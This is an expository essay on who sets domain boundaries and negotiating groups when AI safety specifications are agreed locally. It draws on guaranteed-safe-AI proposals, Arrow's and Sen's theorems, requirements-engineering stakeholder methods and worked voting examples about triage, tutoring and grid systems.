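# Who draws domain boundaries when AI safety specifications are negotiated locally

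## What does it mean to negotiate AI safety specifications locally?

A safety specification states what an AI system must or must not bring about, precisely enough that people can check the system against it. A specification for a hospital triage system might cap the share of emergencies that the system misses. One for a tutoring program might list the subjects it must not raise with a ten-year-old. People disagree about where such limits should lie, and since about 2023 several groups of researchers have argued against setting them once for all AI. They propose that the people affected agree on a separate specification for each domain. A domain is a set of deployments that share one specification, such as hospitals, power grids, or perhaps one country's schools.

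The proposal draws on two fields that have developed mostly apart. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement, so it requires precise specifications. Social choice theory studies mathematically how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and its results explain why a single specification for everybody is so hard to agree on.

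### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what a safety specification would do. Dalrymple wrote it while at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues the same approach. The paper criticises current practice because testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper proposes a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components and is closer to the certification of aircraft or nuclear plants.

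The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. For hospital triage, it would have to cover how patients with given symptoms deteriorate and what happens to them if they wait. The second is a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. It might require that the chance of a patient with a life-threatening condition waiting more than ten minutes stay below one in 100,000. The last is a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. Anyone can audit the proof or bound.

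A proof about the world model applies to the hospital only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is 100, the bound is about 90%. The world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, so the specification partly determines what the engineers look at. If it omits some group of people, nothing obliges anyone to model what happens to them.

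The definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should ideally determine. Such criteria can take the form of a curve that sets how many accidents of each size society will accept per year. The definition leaves open whose deliberation counts, but it makes deliberation worthwhile because outsiders can read and dispute a written specification in a way that they cannot dispute a trained neural network. A proof certificate also lets parties who distrust each other confirm that a system keeps to what they agreed. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which states ratified largely because each side could check on the other.

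They also hold that the right specification "depends on the application domain and context". A self-driving car needs rules about lawful driving and physical harm, while a system that designs molecules for medical research needs a cap on how dangerous the molecules may be. How much a specification captures varies too, and they arrange the options on a scale:

- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges rates the system's safety by intuition.
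- Level 2: a text in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets.
- Level 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise.
- Level 4: formal logic at the top, with neural networks standing in for hard concepts.
- Level 5: a specification in parts, which AI systems write and humans audit.
- Level 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties.
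- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts.

Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as that a robot will not collide with anything or that a drone will stay inside a safe region. Specifications are harder to write for more open settings. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on facts from all over the world. It also needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Level 7 would remove any need for local negotiation, because its single specification would already contain the answer for every hospital and school, but it would require humanity to have settled what it wants.

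A purely technical argument for writing AI safety specifications domain by domain is that a narrower setting allows a more concrete specification. This supports having many specifications, but does not by itself justify many negotiations, since a single national regulator could write one specification for triage and another for grid control without consulting anybody. Having a separate group agree on each specification makes sense only if there is reason to think a single body would decide badly or unfairly. Proponents draw much of their case for this from social choice theory.

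### The aggregation problem

Suppose three people have to choose a strict, medium or lax limit on how often a triage system may miss an emergency. They rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | strict | medium | lax |
| Triage nurse | medium | lax | strict |
| Hospital manager | lax | strict | medium |

The nurse ranks the strict limit last because a system that almost never misses an emergency raises so many false alarms that the ward gets backed up. The manager likes the lax limit because it is cheap, but prefers strict to medium because the hospital's insurer gives a discount only for strict certification.

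Now they vote on the options in pairs. Strict beats medium by two to one (advocate and manager), medium beats lax by two to one (advocate and nurse), and lax beats strict by two to one (nurse and manager). Each person ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever they choose, two of the three would prefer another option. If they vote on one pair and then put the winner against the third option, the order decides the result. Lax wins if they start with strict against medium, and strict wins if they start with medium against lax.

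Majority voting does not always produce a cycle like this. If the manager had ranked medium second, medium would have beaten both rivals. More generally, when the options lie along a line and everybody prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people selects the favourite of the person in the middle. But a real specification limits several things at once (missed emergencies, false alarms, waiting times, the use of patient records), so the options usually can't be arranged along a single line.

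Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the theorem, Arrow asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings. (Social choice theorists call this "universal domain". The word has nothing to do with domains of deployment.)
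- The group ranking is complete and transitive: it compares every pair of options, and if it places strict above medium and medium above lax, it places strict above lax.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's preferences prevail whatever the others want. Arrow thus made precise what we will call the aggregation problem, the difficulty of turning conflicting preferences into one collective choice by a rule that is both fair and consistent.

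Collective choice is still possible under the theorem, but Conitzer and colleagues take its practical lesson to be that a group which wants no dictator and no vetoes has to give up the independence condition, as many respectable voting rules do. These rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each pick a different winner. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B. Borda count, which awards points by position, picks C. The group therefore needs to agree on a rule before it can agree on anything else, and anyone who can guess the votes can see which rule favours them.

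AI developers already make this choice, mostly without presenting it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to adjust a language model's behaviour, a company asks many people to compare pairs of answers, fits a scoring model to their choices and trains the language model to score well. Pooling the comparisons amounts to a Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the method does not directly address conflicts between people's preferences, and cites several recent studies in which it gave minority groups less weight.

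### The case for going local

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would rather stop aggregating. Their target is the idea that AI should serve the combined preferences of humanity, whose best-known formal defence is a theorem of John Harsanyi's. Harsanyi worked with numerical utilities, which record how strongly people want things as well as the order in which they rank them, and so he avoided Arrow's result. He showed that if every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

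U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The only contentious step left is setting the weights, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a scale exists, because many people cannot rank all of their own options, let alone other people's. They add that computing the best outcome for everyone would be intractable, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent planner would have an incentive to build one.

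Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which "all relevant stakeholders" would negotiate. For example, an assistant should avoid harmful language and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and nobody has to weigh one norm against the other. The parties agree on high-level standards and leave the details of training to the builders. The standards are justified because people with different values have accepted them, so no one needs to show that they maximise anything.

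Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reaches a similar conclusion from the impossibility theorems themselves. He uses Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights. Sen required that at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference prevails, and that the group never choose an option when everyone prefers another. He showed that no rule can guarantee both for all possible preferences.

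A classroom version shows why. A tutoring system can give a disturbing novel to Ana, to Ben or to neither. Ana disapproves of the book and would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it herself than see Ben do so. Ben would most like Ana to read it, then himself, then nobody. Ana's right over her own reading means that "neither" defeats "Ana". Ben's right over his means that "Ben" defeats "neither". Both of them prefer "Ana" to "Ben". Every option now has something that defeats it. (Mishra's own example, about three statements that a chatbot might make on a political party, does not work with the rankings he gives it, since one of the three outputs satisfies both rights and the unanimity condition. Sen's theorem is sound regardless.)

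Mishra concludes that a system trained by democratic feedback cannot respect everybody's private preferences, and that developers should expect to build "a family of aligned models for specific tasks/groups". The first conclusion follows from Sen's theorem. The second has weaker support, because making the group smaller does not avoid Sen's theorem or Arrow's. Sen's needs only two people and three options, so a single classroom is big enough for it, and a three-person hospital committee is big enough for Arrow's.

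Making the group more alike might let a local negotiation escape Arrow's theorem. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions leaves out the first, that the rule must handle any combination of rankings. Local negotiation has a better chance of relaxing this condition than any of the others. If participants share enough context to rank the options in roughly the same order, a majority cycle may never arise. The number of people matters much less. When three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a majority cycle. With a very large electorate, the figure rises only to about 8.8%.

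Having fewer parties does help when they bargain instead of voting, because each extra party is another possible veto. The parties also don't need to rank all the options, as Arrow required. They only need to find one that each can accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) models the approval of AI systems this way. Each stakeholder judges proposals by their own measure and approves one that does at least as well as what the developer would otherwise deploy. Such a proposal may not exist, and the paper starts from the observation that a single configuration of a model may not satisfy every stakeholder. If the parties find no acceptable proposal, they stay with the default, and whoever benefits from it has little reason to compromise.

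Shared context also makes risks easier to discuss. Judging whether a general-purpose system is safe enough overall means adding up very different risks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods for doing this at the frontier as underdeveloped, partly because the systems are used in such diverse contexts. A hospital's staff and patients can at least argue about risk in terms they all understand, such as the number of missed emergencies.

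Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the parties may fail to agree. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, they think this does little harm, because each party can run its own system its own way. Where a system does affect outsiders, disagreement could end in conflict or exploitation, and they hope for at least minimal safety standards. They also allow developers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which avoids much of the negotiation but still requires someone to say which people. They come close to this point just before their conclusion, where they remark that if AI is to follow standards we would collectively endorse, there needs to be a "we" to endorse them.

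### Two boundaries

Every version of the proposal therefore depends on two boundaries that it does not itself set. The first determines which deployments, or uses of AI, fall under the same specification. The second determines who belongs to the negotiating group, meaning the people and organisations entitled to agree that specification. A partition sets both boundaries by dividing all deployments into domains and assigning a negotiating group to each.

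The proposals tend to draw one boundary, either between uses of AI or between groups of people, and take the other for granted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide AI by social role and describe the people involved only as "relevant". Conitzer and colleagues start with an assumed population of stakeholders whom a system will affect. When they consider having several AI systems, they divide the people, either in advance (each country builds a system on its own citizens' feedback) or afterwards, according to the feedback people gave. Joel Leibo and colleagues, who picture society as a patchwork of communities with their own norms for AI, divide by community. Mishra combines the two boundaries in the phrase "tasks/groups". Conitzer and colleagues do at least warn that a split may divide people needlessly, cut across existing institutions (a federal government may need one system for all its citizens),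 or lead to conflict between the separate systems.

For example, a company might license one general-purpose model to three customers in the same region. Hospitals would use it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, schools would use it as a tutor, and the electricity grid operator would use it to balance supply and demand and, in a shortage, to choose which districts lose power. A reasonable person might defend any of the following three ways to divide these uses into domains.

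| Partition | Domains | Negotiating groups |
|---|---|---|
| By sector | Triage | Clinicians, patients, hospital managers |
| | Tutoring | Teachers, parents, pupils |
| | Grid operation | Engineers, energy companies, customers |
| By severity of failure | Triage and grid operation together | Safety regulators, emergency services, both operators, residents who depend on either service |
| | Tutoring | Teachers, parents, pupils |
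| By place | All three uses in this region | The region's residents, through elected representatives |
| | All three uses in the next region | That region's residents, likewise |

These are a small selection. Three deployments can form domains in five ways and ten deployments in 115,975, not counting the choice of negotiators.

The choice of partition affects how much say a dialysis patient who depends on a machine at home has over the decisions that affect her. Under the partition by sector, she can help set the limits for triage, but the grid's negotiating group makes the rule that decides whether her district loses power. In that group she is one customer among millions, if she is represented at all. What happens to her in a blackout is then largely a spillover, an effect of a decision in one domain on people outside its negotiating group. The partition by severity gives her a seat in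 the group that makes both decisions. The partition by place gives her a vote on everything, but power lines cross regional borders, so a neighboring region's decisions may still cut off her power. It also gives residents without children as much say over the school tutor as parents have, and some parents would object to that.

Membership can change the outcome even when the domain stays fixed. In the example of three people choosing a limit for missed emergencies, excluding any one of them ends the cycle, and each exclusion removes a different option. Without the patient advocate, the other two both prefer lax to strict, so strict is ruled out. Without the manager, both prefer medium to lax, so lax is ruled out. Without the nurse, both prefer strict to medium, so medium is ruled out. Whoever chooses the members can see in advance which option an exclusion will remove.

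## Why do ordinary engineering projects rarely face the boundary question?

Engineers were negotiating specifications among people who disagree long before anyone proposed doing so for AI safety. They do this in requirements engineering, the part of systems and software development that establishes what a system has to do. On every project, requirements engineers have to settle what the system covers (its scope) and whom to consult about it (its stakeholders). Local negotiation of AI specifications depends on much the same two boundaries, but requirements engineers seldom get stuck on either, mainly because somebody is paying for the system and can decide when they have included enough and consulted enough people.

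### Negotiating with the people in the room

The field's best-known negotiation method is WinWin, which Barry Boehm and his colleagues at the University of Southern California proposed in 1994. Most of the techniques that *A Systematic Mapping of Software Requirements Negotiation Techniques* identified are variations on it. *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000) motivates the method with projects in which two parties gain at the expense of a third. For example, a developer and a customer can save money by building a quick and sloppy product and leaving the users to cope with it. Such deals usually turn out badly for everyone, because the developer's reputation suffers and the customer pays to have the work redone. WinWin therefore brings together the "success-critical" stakeholders, whose cooperation the project needs, and looks for commitments that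 all of them accept.

Each participant begins by entering win conditions, the things they need from the project. For a hospital triage system, a nurse might ask for at most five false alarms per shift, and a patient advocate for at most one missed emergency in 10,000. A win condition that everyone accepts becomes an agreement. If somebody objects, the group records the conflict as an issue and proposes options for resolving it, such as having a doctor check borderline cases. An option becomes an agreement once everyone accepts it. The negotiation ends when agreements cover every win condition and no issue remains open, which Boehm calls the WinWin equilibrium.

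This test applies only to the participants. If four people have reached equilibrium and one leaves, the other three are still in equilibrium. The test can therefore never show that somebody is missing, and leaving out a difficult person makes it easier to pass.

The participants do have some say over scope. In EasyWinWin, a later version of the method, they start by commenting on an outline of topics, and a moderator reviews their comments with them and edits the outline. *Diverse Stakeholder Convergence* (Kukreja, 2018) likewise lists "project scoping" as the first step of a WinWin negotiation. But none of EasyWinWin's nine stages covers the choice of participants. *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000), which describes the wider process of building a system in repeated cycles, requires all success-critical stakeholders to take part at the start of each cycle. It also warns against letting their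 "overparticipation" hold up progress, so someone on the project has to judge how much participation is too much.

An example in the same work suggests who that is likely to be. In the early 1980s, the contractor TRW and a large government organisation agreed on an information system for more than a thousand users. They wrote a response time of under one second into the contract, based largely on surveys of what users needed. After 2,000 pages of requirements, the architects found that this would push the cost to nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype, learned that four seconds would satisfy users 90% of the time, and chose a design that cost $30 million. The one-second limit had suited the users well enough, and it came up for renegotiation because of what it would cost the customer.

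### Finding the stakeholders

WinWin starts from a list of stakeholders. Helen Sharp, Anthony Finkelstein and Galal Galal described how to compile one in *Stakeholder Identification in the Requirements Engineering Process* (1999). The analyst starts with a baseline group of users, developers, decision-makers and "legislators", such as regulators and professional bodies, whose rules constrain the system. For each baseline role, the analyst looks for suppliers (who provide it with information or do supporting tasks), clients (who receive or inspect what it produces) and satellites (who deal with it in some other way). These people have suppliers, clients and satellites of their own, so the analyst repeats the search for each of them.

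In the triage example, the nurses who use the system belong to the baseline. Ambulance crews give them information, and ward doctors receive patients from them. The crews depend on dispatchers and the wards on the electricity grid, so within a few steps the search reaches the power company, and could go on to reach almost anyone.

Alexander (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders*, summarises a method in which the analyst asks each person who else is worth talking to, and stops when no new names come up or the new names are irrelevant. A hospital is connected to so many people that new names may never run out. In that case, the search ends only when somebody judges the remaining names irrelevant. The person judging is usually an analyst working for the project's sponsor, the person or organisation that commissions and pays for the system. The sponsor is typically also the analyst's first contact.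 Alexander considers the method sensible but expects it to find only the stakeholders everybody already knows.

Other methods make the sponsor's point of view explicit. *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering* (Glinz and Wieringa, 2007) starts with a broad list that includes regulators and people whom the system will harm, then ranks the roles by what would happen if the project ignored them. A role is critical if neglecting it might end the project or make the system useless, and minor if neglecting it would barely affect the system. The scale measures danger to the system, which can differ greatly from danger to the person. The home dialysis patient could die in a blackout and still count as a minor stakeholder in the grid operator's software, unless a regulator or a court took up her case.

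The National Academies' *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) gives a practical reason for ranking people this way: stakeholders who face an unsatisfactory outcome will generally refuse to cooperate, and the system will fail. That is a good reason to satisfy the people whose cooperation a project needs, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Slides from INCOSE, the international body for systems engineers, add that a project can hardly make progress when many stakeholders all have equal rights, because nobody can trade off two conflicting requirements of equal priority. Somebody has to set unequal priorities, just as somebody has to set the weights in Harsanyi's sum of utilities.

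Sometimes a project can identify its stakeholders from the organisation chart, so nobody has to argue about who is relevant. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes a project to replace an old validation and calculation system. The researchers took their candidates from the structure of a single team, according to each person's responsibilities, and ended with a list of 14. Contracts can also settle disputes about what a project includes. Alexander describes a developer who expects only to design, code and test a program, while the purchaser also expects installation and operator training. He thinks a legal dispute is then likely, but the parties at least have a contract to argue about and a court that can interpret it.

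None of these papers states as a general rule that the sponsor ends the search, but it is hard to see how their methods would finish if nobody in that position did.

A sponsor can also stop looking for stakeholders too early. In *StakeNet*, Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein asked stakeholders to recommend others, built a social network from the recommendations and used it to rank everyone by importance. They tried this on a project for a system with 30,000 users, surveying and interviewing 68 stakeholders, and found a critical role that the project had overlooked. The omission had significantly affected the project's success, so the sponsor had good reason to want to know about it. If only the people left out had suffered, the sponsor would have had much less reason to look for them.

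### When there are several owners

If sponsors keep the boundary question from coming up, it should come up more often in projects where nobody is clearly in charge. Boehm describes a possible case in STARS, a $100 million programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its monthly meetings brought together three main contractors, their three commercial counterparts, representatives of the Army, Navy and Air Force, DARPA's own staff and several smaller contractors. Each meeting produced an agreement that felt like progress, but by the next one the participants had each reinterpreted it and lost most of that progress. They took six months to reach a shared vision, which Boehm thinks software for negotiating between meetings could have cut to one or two. He mentions no dispute about who should attend, but that is probably because DARPA was paying, so STARS is only a weak test.

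GÉANT, which links Europe's national research networks, comes closer to having several owners, since its projects can involve organisations from many countries. *Best practices for software maturity improvement* (2020) gives GÉANT's software teams a procedure for finding stakeholders. They draw up an initial list, publish it, ask those on it for more names and update it periodically. While drawing up the initial list, they should also look for a "dominant stakeholder", the one most interested in the outcome, so a team without an obvious sponsor is supposed to look for something close to one.

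Stakeholders are even harder to identify for software platforms on which many independent companies build products. Researchers at IVI, an institute at Maynooth University in Ireland, consider it often impossible to identify them all, because there are too many and the interfaces are open. They suggest that key stakeholders could represent the passive ones. Requirements managers interviewed for *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems* (2021) wanted to identify every type of stakeholder and then pick out the critical ones for each release. The platform's managers therefore decide which stakeholders matter, even though other companies pay for much of what is built on it.

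Outsiders have more power to reopen the scope of public infrastructure projects. Massachusetts sponsored the project to put Boston's central motorway underground and treated it mainly as a road. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, objected that more traffic would mean dirtier air. Under legal pressure, the state committed in 1990 to a list of public transport projects as compensation, including an extension of the Green Line tram to Somerville and Medford, which opened in 2022. The state could not keep the scope it wanted, but the dispute was manageable because both sides were subject to the same environmental law and courts. The claim about sponsors therefore needs amending, because where outsiders can challenge the sponsor, an authority above both has the last word.

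### Ulrich's boundary critique

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, worried about how easily project teams settle these matters without discussing them. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), he argued that every plan rests on boundary judgements, assumptions about whose interests and which facts belong to the problem. Data cannot supply these judgements, because the planner needs them to decide which data to collect. Experts have no special authority over them either. For example, a doctor knows more than a patient about strokes, but no more about whether a family's night in the waiting room should count against a plan.

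Ulrich's method, critical systems heuristics, consists of twelve questions in four groups, covering a plan's motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People ask each question twice, first about what the plan is and then about what it ought to be. A difference between the two answers reveals a boundary judgement worth arguing about. For a hospital triage system, people might answer one question from each group as follows.

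| Question | What is the case | What someone might say ought to be the case |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests does the system serve? | The hospital's and those of patients in the emergency department | Also those of people waiting at home for an ambulance that is queuing outside |
| Who can change the measure of success? | The hospital's managers | A board that includes patients |
| Whose knowledge counts as expertise? | That of engineers and emergency doctors | Also that of triage nurses and of patients whose symptoms staff often misread |
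| Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | An advocate whom the hospital selects | Someone whom those people can choose and dismiss |

Ulrich separates the people involved in planning from those who are affected but not involved. He wants the second group to have a witness who speaks for them and a chance to reject the planners' assumptions themselves. They only have to show that the plan depends on a boundary the planners cannot prove right. They do not have to prove that their own boundary is right. This gives standing to people whose concerns would count as minor in a ranking by project risk. Whether everyone affected should have a say, as the all-affected principle holds, is a further question.

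Ulrich's twelve questions have no built-in stopping point, because deciding who should speak for the uninvolved requires another boundary judgement. A hospital could work through all twelve and still need someone to decide whether to buy the system. The questions provide a way to challenge that decision.

### From one system to many uses

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) similarly argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot settle what it means for an AI system to be safe, and that developers face a dilemma between inclusion and resolution. Inclusion concerns who is involved or affected, how power is divided among them and where the system's boundaries lie. Resolution concerns what the project should deliver and how the participants will reach decisions. A project needs enough perspectives to earn people's trust, but it must also produce requirements that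 engineers can meet.

To handle the dilemma, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to resolve in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from working, and to leave the rest for stakeholders to judge. They also want channels for dissent and the option of not building the system if no consensus emerges. Once the system is running, people should be able to withdraw from it (exit) or get their concerns heard (voice). A patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious cannot withdraw, so triage has to rely almost entirely on voice.

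These proposals would make it harder to overlook people, but they don't specify who decides whether enough perspectives are present. Dobbe and colleagues say that this work cannot be left to designers and developers alone, but they don't name who makes the final decision. Their test for which disagreements to resolve first also depends on what counts as successful operation, which the groups involved may disagree about.

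The difficulty grows when developers reuse one model across many sectors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that risk management standards ask an organisation to state a system's intended use and the organisation's role, such as producer, provider or customer, and to set boundaries accordingly. EU law similarly relies on the provider's stated "intended purpose". This approach suits a device with one use, but a frontier AI company may be both producer and provider, and other firms may adapt its model for purposes it never considered. The paper finds little guidance on drawing boundaries around such composite systems, and no standard way to record the dependencies between their parts or who is responsible where those parts meet.

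Longer lists of stakeholders don't solve this. One international standard the paper discusses names customers, suppliers, regulators, affected communities and, finally, society at large. Such a list leaves nobody out, so a project can't use it to decide when to stop looking for stakeholders.

The paper treats how to set boundaries consistently for reused systems as an unsolved challenge to traditional risk management, and assigns it jointly to regulators, AI developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies. It classes engaging affected people as a shortcoming in implementation, a category it uses where consensus already exists. That seems optimistic, because people are far from agreeing on who is affected when one model serves hospitals, schools and power grids in dozens of countries.

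The sponsor of an ordinary project is its boundary-setter because it has the effective power to choose or change the boundaries. Other people mostly accept this because the sponsor is paying for one particular system and has to obey the law. A hospital can set the boundaries for its own triage software, and a developer can set them for the underlying model. But nobody has commissioned all AI deployments taken together, no contract defines their combined scope, and no court has jurisdiction over everyone they affect. A powerful government or company might still impose boundaries on much of the world, but the people it left out would have little reason to accept its right to do so.

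## Is choosing the boundaries the same aggregation problem again?

A project's sponsor can draw boundaries alone. Where nobody can do that, the people affected would have to choose the boundaries together, perhaps by voting. Because this is also a collective choice, it would often, though not always, run into the same aggregation problem that proponents of local negotiation hoped to avoid. The three examples below use invented numbers to show when it does.

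### Who is in which group

Nine people use three hospitals. Four of them want a strict limit (S) on how many emergencies a triage system may miss, and five want a lax one (L). Each negotiating group decides by majority.

| Partition | Result | People who get the limit they want |
|---|---|---|
| One group of nine | Lax at all three hospitals | 5 |
| SSL, SSL, LLL | Strict at two, lax at one | 7 |
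| SSS, SLL, LLL | Strict at one, lax at two | 8 |

Everyone holds the same opinion in every row. The lax camp wins everywhere when all nine decide together, but it loses two hospitals under the middle partition. Two of its members are each outvoted by two strict members, while the other three share a group where two votes would have been enough. Any split into threes gives the strict camp at least one hospital, because at least two of its four members must share a group. Of the 280 possible splits, 220 give it one hospital and 60 give it two.

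The political economist Charles Plott expressed the general point as preferences × institutions ⇒ outcomes. If the institution changes, the outcome may change even if everyone's preferences stay the same. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* illustrates the formula with five friends choosing a restaurant.

Whether the nine can agree on a partition depends on how much they care about each other's hospitals. If each person cares only about their own, the last partition in the table beats the single group by three votes to none and the middle partition by two to one, with everyone else indifferent. If the groups can also differ in size, the four can form one group and the five another. Everybody then gets the limit they want, which is the best case for local negotiation.

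However, patients in an ambulance cannot sort themselves into hospitals by opinion. If ambulances go wherever there is a free bed, all nine people have reason to care about all three hospitals. The lax camp then prefers the single group to any split into threes and wins that vote by five to four, the same margin by which it would have won a direct vote on the limit. There is no cycle, but the option of local negotiation does not help the other four. They can only get a strict hospital if somebody other than the majority draws the boundaries.

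### What counts as one issue

Boundaries matter even when the same people take part in every decision. Suppose a grid engineer, a budget officer and a patients' representative must decide how many thousand hours a year inspectors should spend on the region's triage system (x) and on its grid software (y). Their ideal points are (1, 5), (3, 1) and (5, 3), and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal.

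The obvious approach is to treat triage and the grid as separate issues and choose the median on each. The three want 1, 3 and 5 for triage, and 5, 1 and 3 for the grid, so both medians are 3 and the outcome is (3, 3).

They could instead decide on the total hours and the difference between the two systems. The totals they want are 6, 4 and 8, with a median of 6. The differences (triage minus grid) are −4, 2 and 2, with a median of 2. Together, these medians give (4, 2). The budget officer and the patients' representative both prefer this to (3, 3), so they have a reason to vote to redefine the issues.

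If an hour of triage inspection costs twice as much as an hour on the grid, the three might instead decide on the total cost, 2x + y, and on how to split the money, measured by 2y − x. The medians are 7 and 1, so the outcome is (2.6, 1.8). The table shows how far each outcome is from each person's ideal.

| Issues | Outcome | Grid engineer | Budget officer | Patients' representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
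| Triage hours and grid hours | (3, 3) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total hours and difference | (4, 2) | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total cost and split | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

A majority prefers the second definition to the first. The engineer and the budget officer prefer the third to the second, and the engineer and the patients' representative prefer the first to the third. Majority preferences over how to define the issues therefore form a cycle, even though each person's preferences are separable, meaning that what they want for triage does not depend on the decision about the grid.

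### Which groups share a domain

In the last example, any two of three hospital networks can form a domain with one shared specification. The pair gains 3 units a year by sharing the cost of checking their systems against that specification. The network that hosts the work keeps 2 units, its partner gets 1, and the network left out gets nothing.

| Networks that share a domain | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
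|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose networks 1 and 2 share a domain. Network 2 would gain by hosting a domain with network 3 instead, and network 3 would gain by joining it, so the pairing of 2 and 3 wins by two votes to one. But networks 3 and 1 both do better as a pair than when 2 and 3 are together, so that pairing wins next. Networks 1 and 2 then both prefer their original pairing, which wins in turn. Every pairing loses to another, which is the same cycle as in the vote on the triage limit, but over partitions instead of limits.

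### The general argument

In each of these examples, let f(P) be the outcome that people expect from partition P. Someone who prefers f(P) to f(Q) has a reason to prefer P to Q, so their ranking of outcomes also gives them a ranking of partitions. A rule for choosing the partition then has to combine people's rankings of partitions, just as a rule for choosing the specification directly would have to combine their rankings of outcomes.

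Arrow's theorem applies to the choice of boundaries when there are at least three partitions with different expected outcomes and people might rank them in any order. Choosing boundaries instead of specifications does not by itself relax any of Arrow's conditions.

The requirement that people might rank the partitions in any order does not always hold, because a partition's outcome depends on what its members want. In the nine-person example there are only two possible limits. People who care about all three hospitals can only rank partitions by the number of strict hospitals, from most to fewest or fewest to most, so no cycle can arise. The examples with inspection hours and hospital networks show that cycles can arise in other cases. Choosing boundaries may also be harder than choosing a specification, because there are usually more options.

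Proposals for democratic control of AI sometimes leave this problem to others. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective decisions at every stage of an AI system's development, from whether to build it to how it behaves in use. They note that each group of stakeholders may deserve a different weight at different stages, and call this a question of "meta-governance" that people should also settle democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They then discuss how to combine preferences once the weights are set. A weight of zero excludes a group, so the council would be deciding who belongs to each negotiating group. Its members could foresee the results as well as anyone else, and someone would have to choose those members.

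### Shepsle, Riker and the US Congress

Political scientists had much the same argument about the US Congress. In the late 1970s, Richard McKelvey, Linda Cohen and Norman Schofield proved theorems about majority votes on several issues at once. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) summarizes their finding that cycles almost always exist and run through nearly the whole range of options. Congress does not reverse its policies every week, even though some scholars concluded from these results that "anything can happen" in politics.

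Legislatures divide their work among committees, give each committee jurisdiction over certain issues, and restrict the amendments members may propose. Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) that these arrangements, together with members' preferences, can produce a stable outcome, which he called a structure-induced equilibrium. He thought the idea applied to many other kinds of organisation.

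In the inspection example, suppose triage hours and grid hours belong to separate jurisdictions, and nobody may propose changing both at once. From (3, 3), any change to a single number, such as a move to (4, 3) or (3, 2), loses by two votes to one. A move to (4, 2) would win, but it isn't allowed because it changes both numbers. The boundary between the two issues keeps the outcome stable by preventing a vote that a majority would like to hold.

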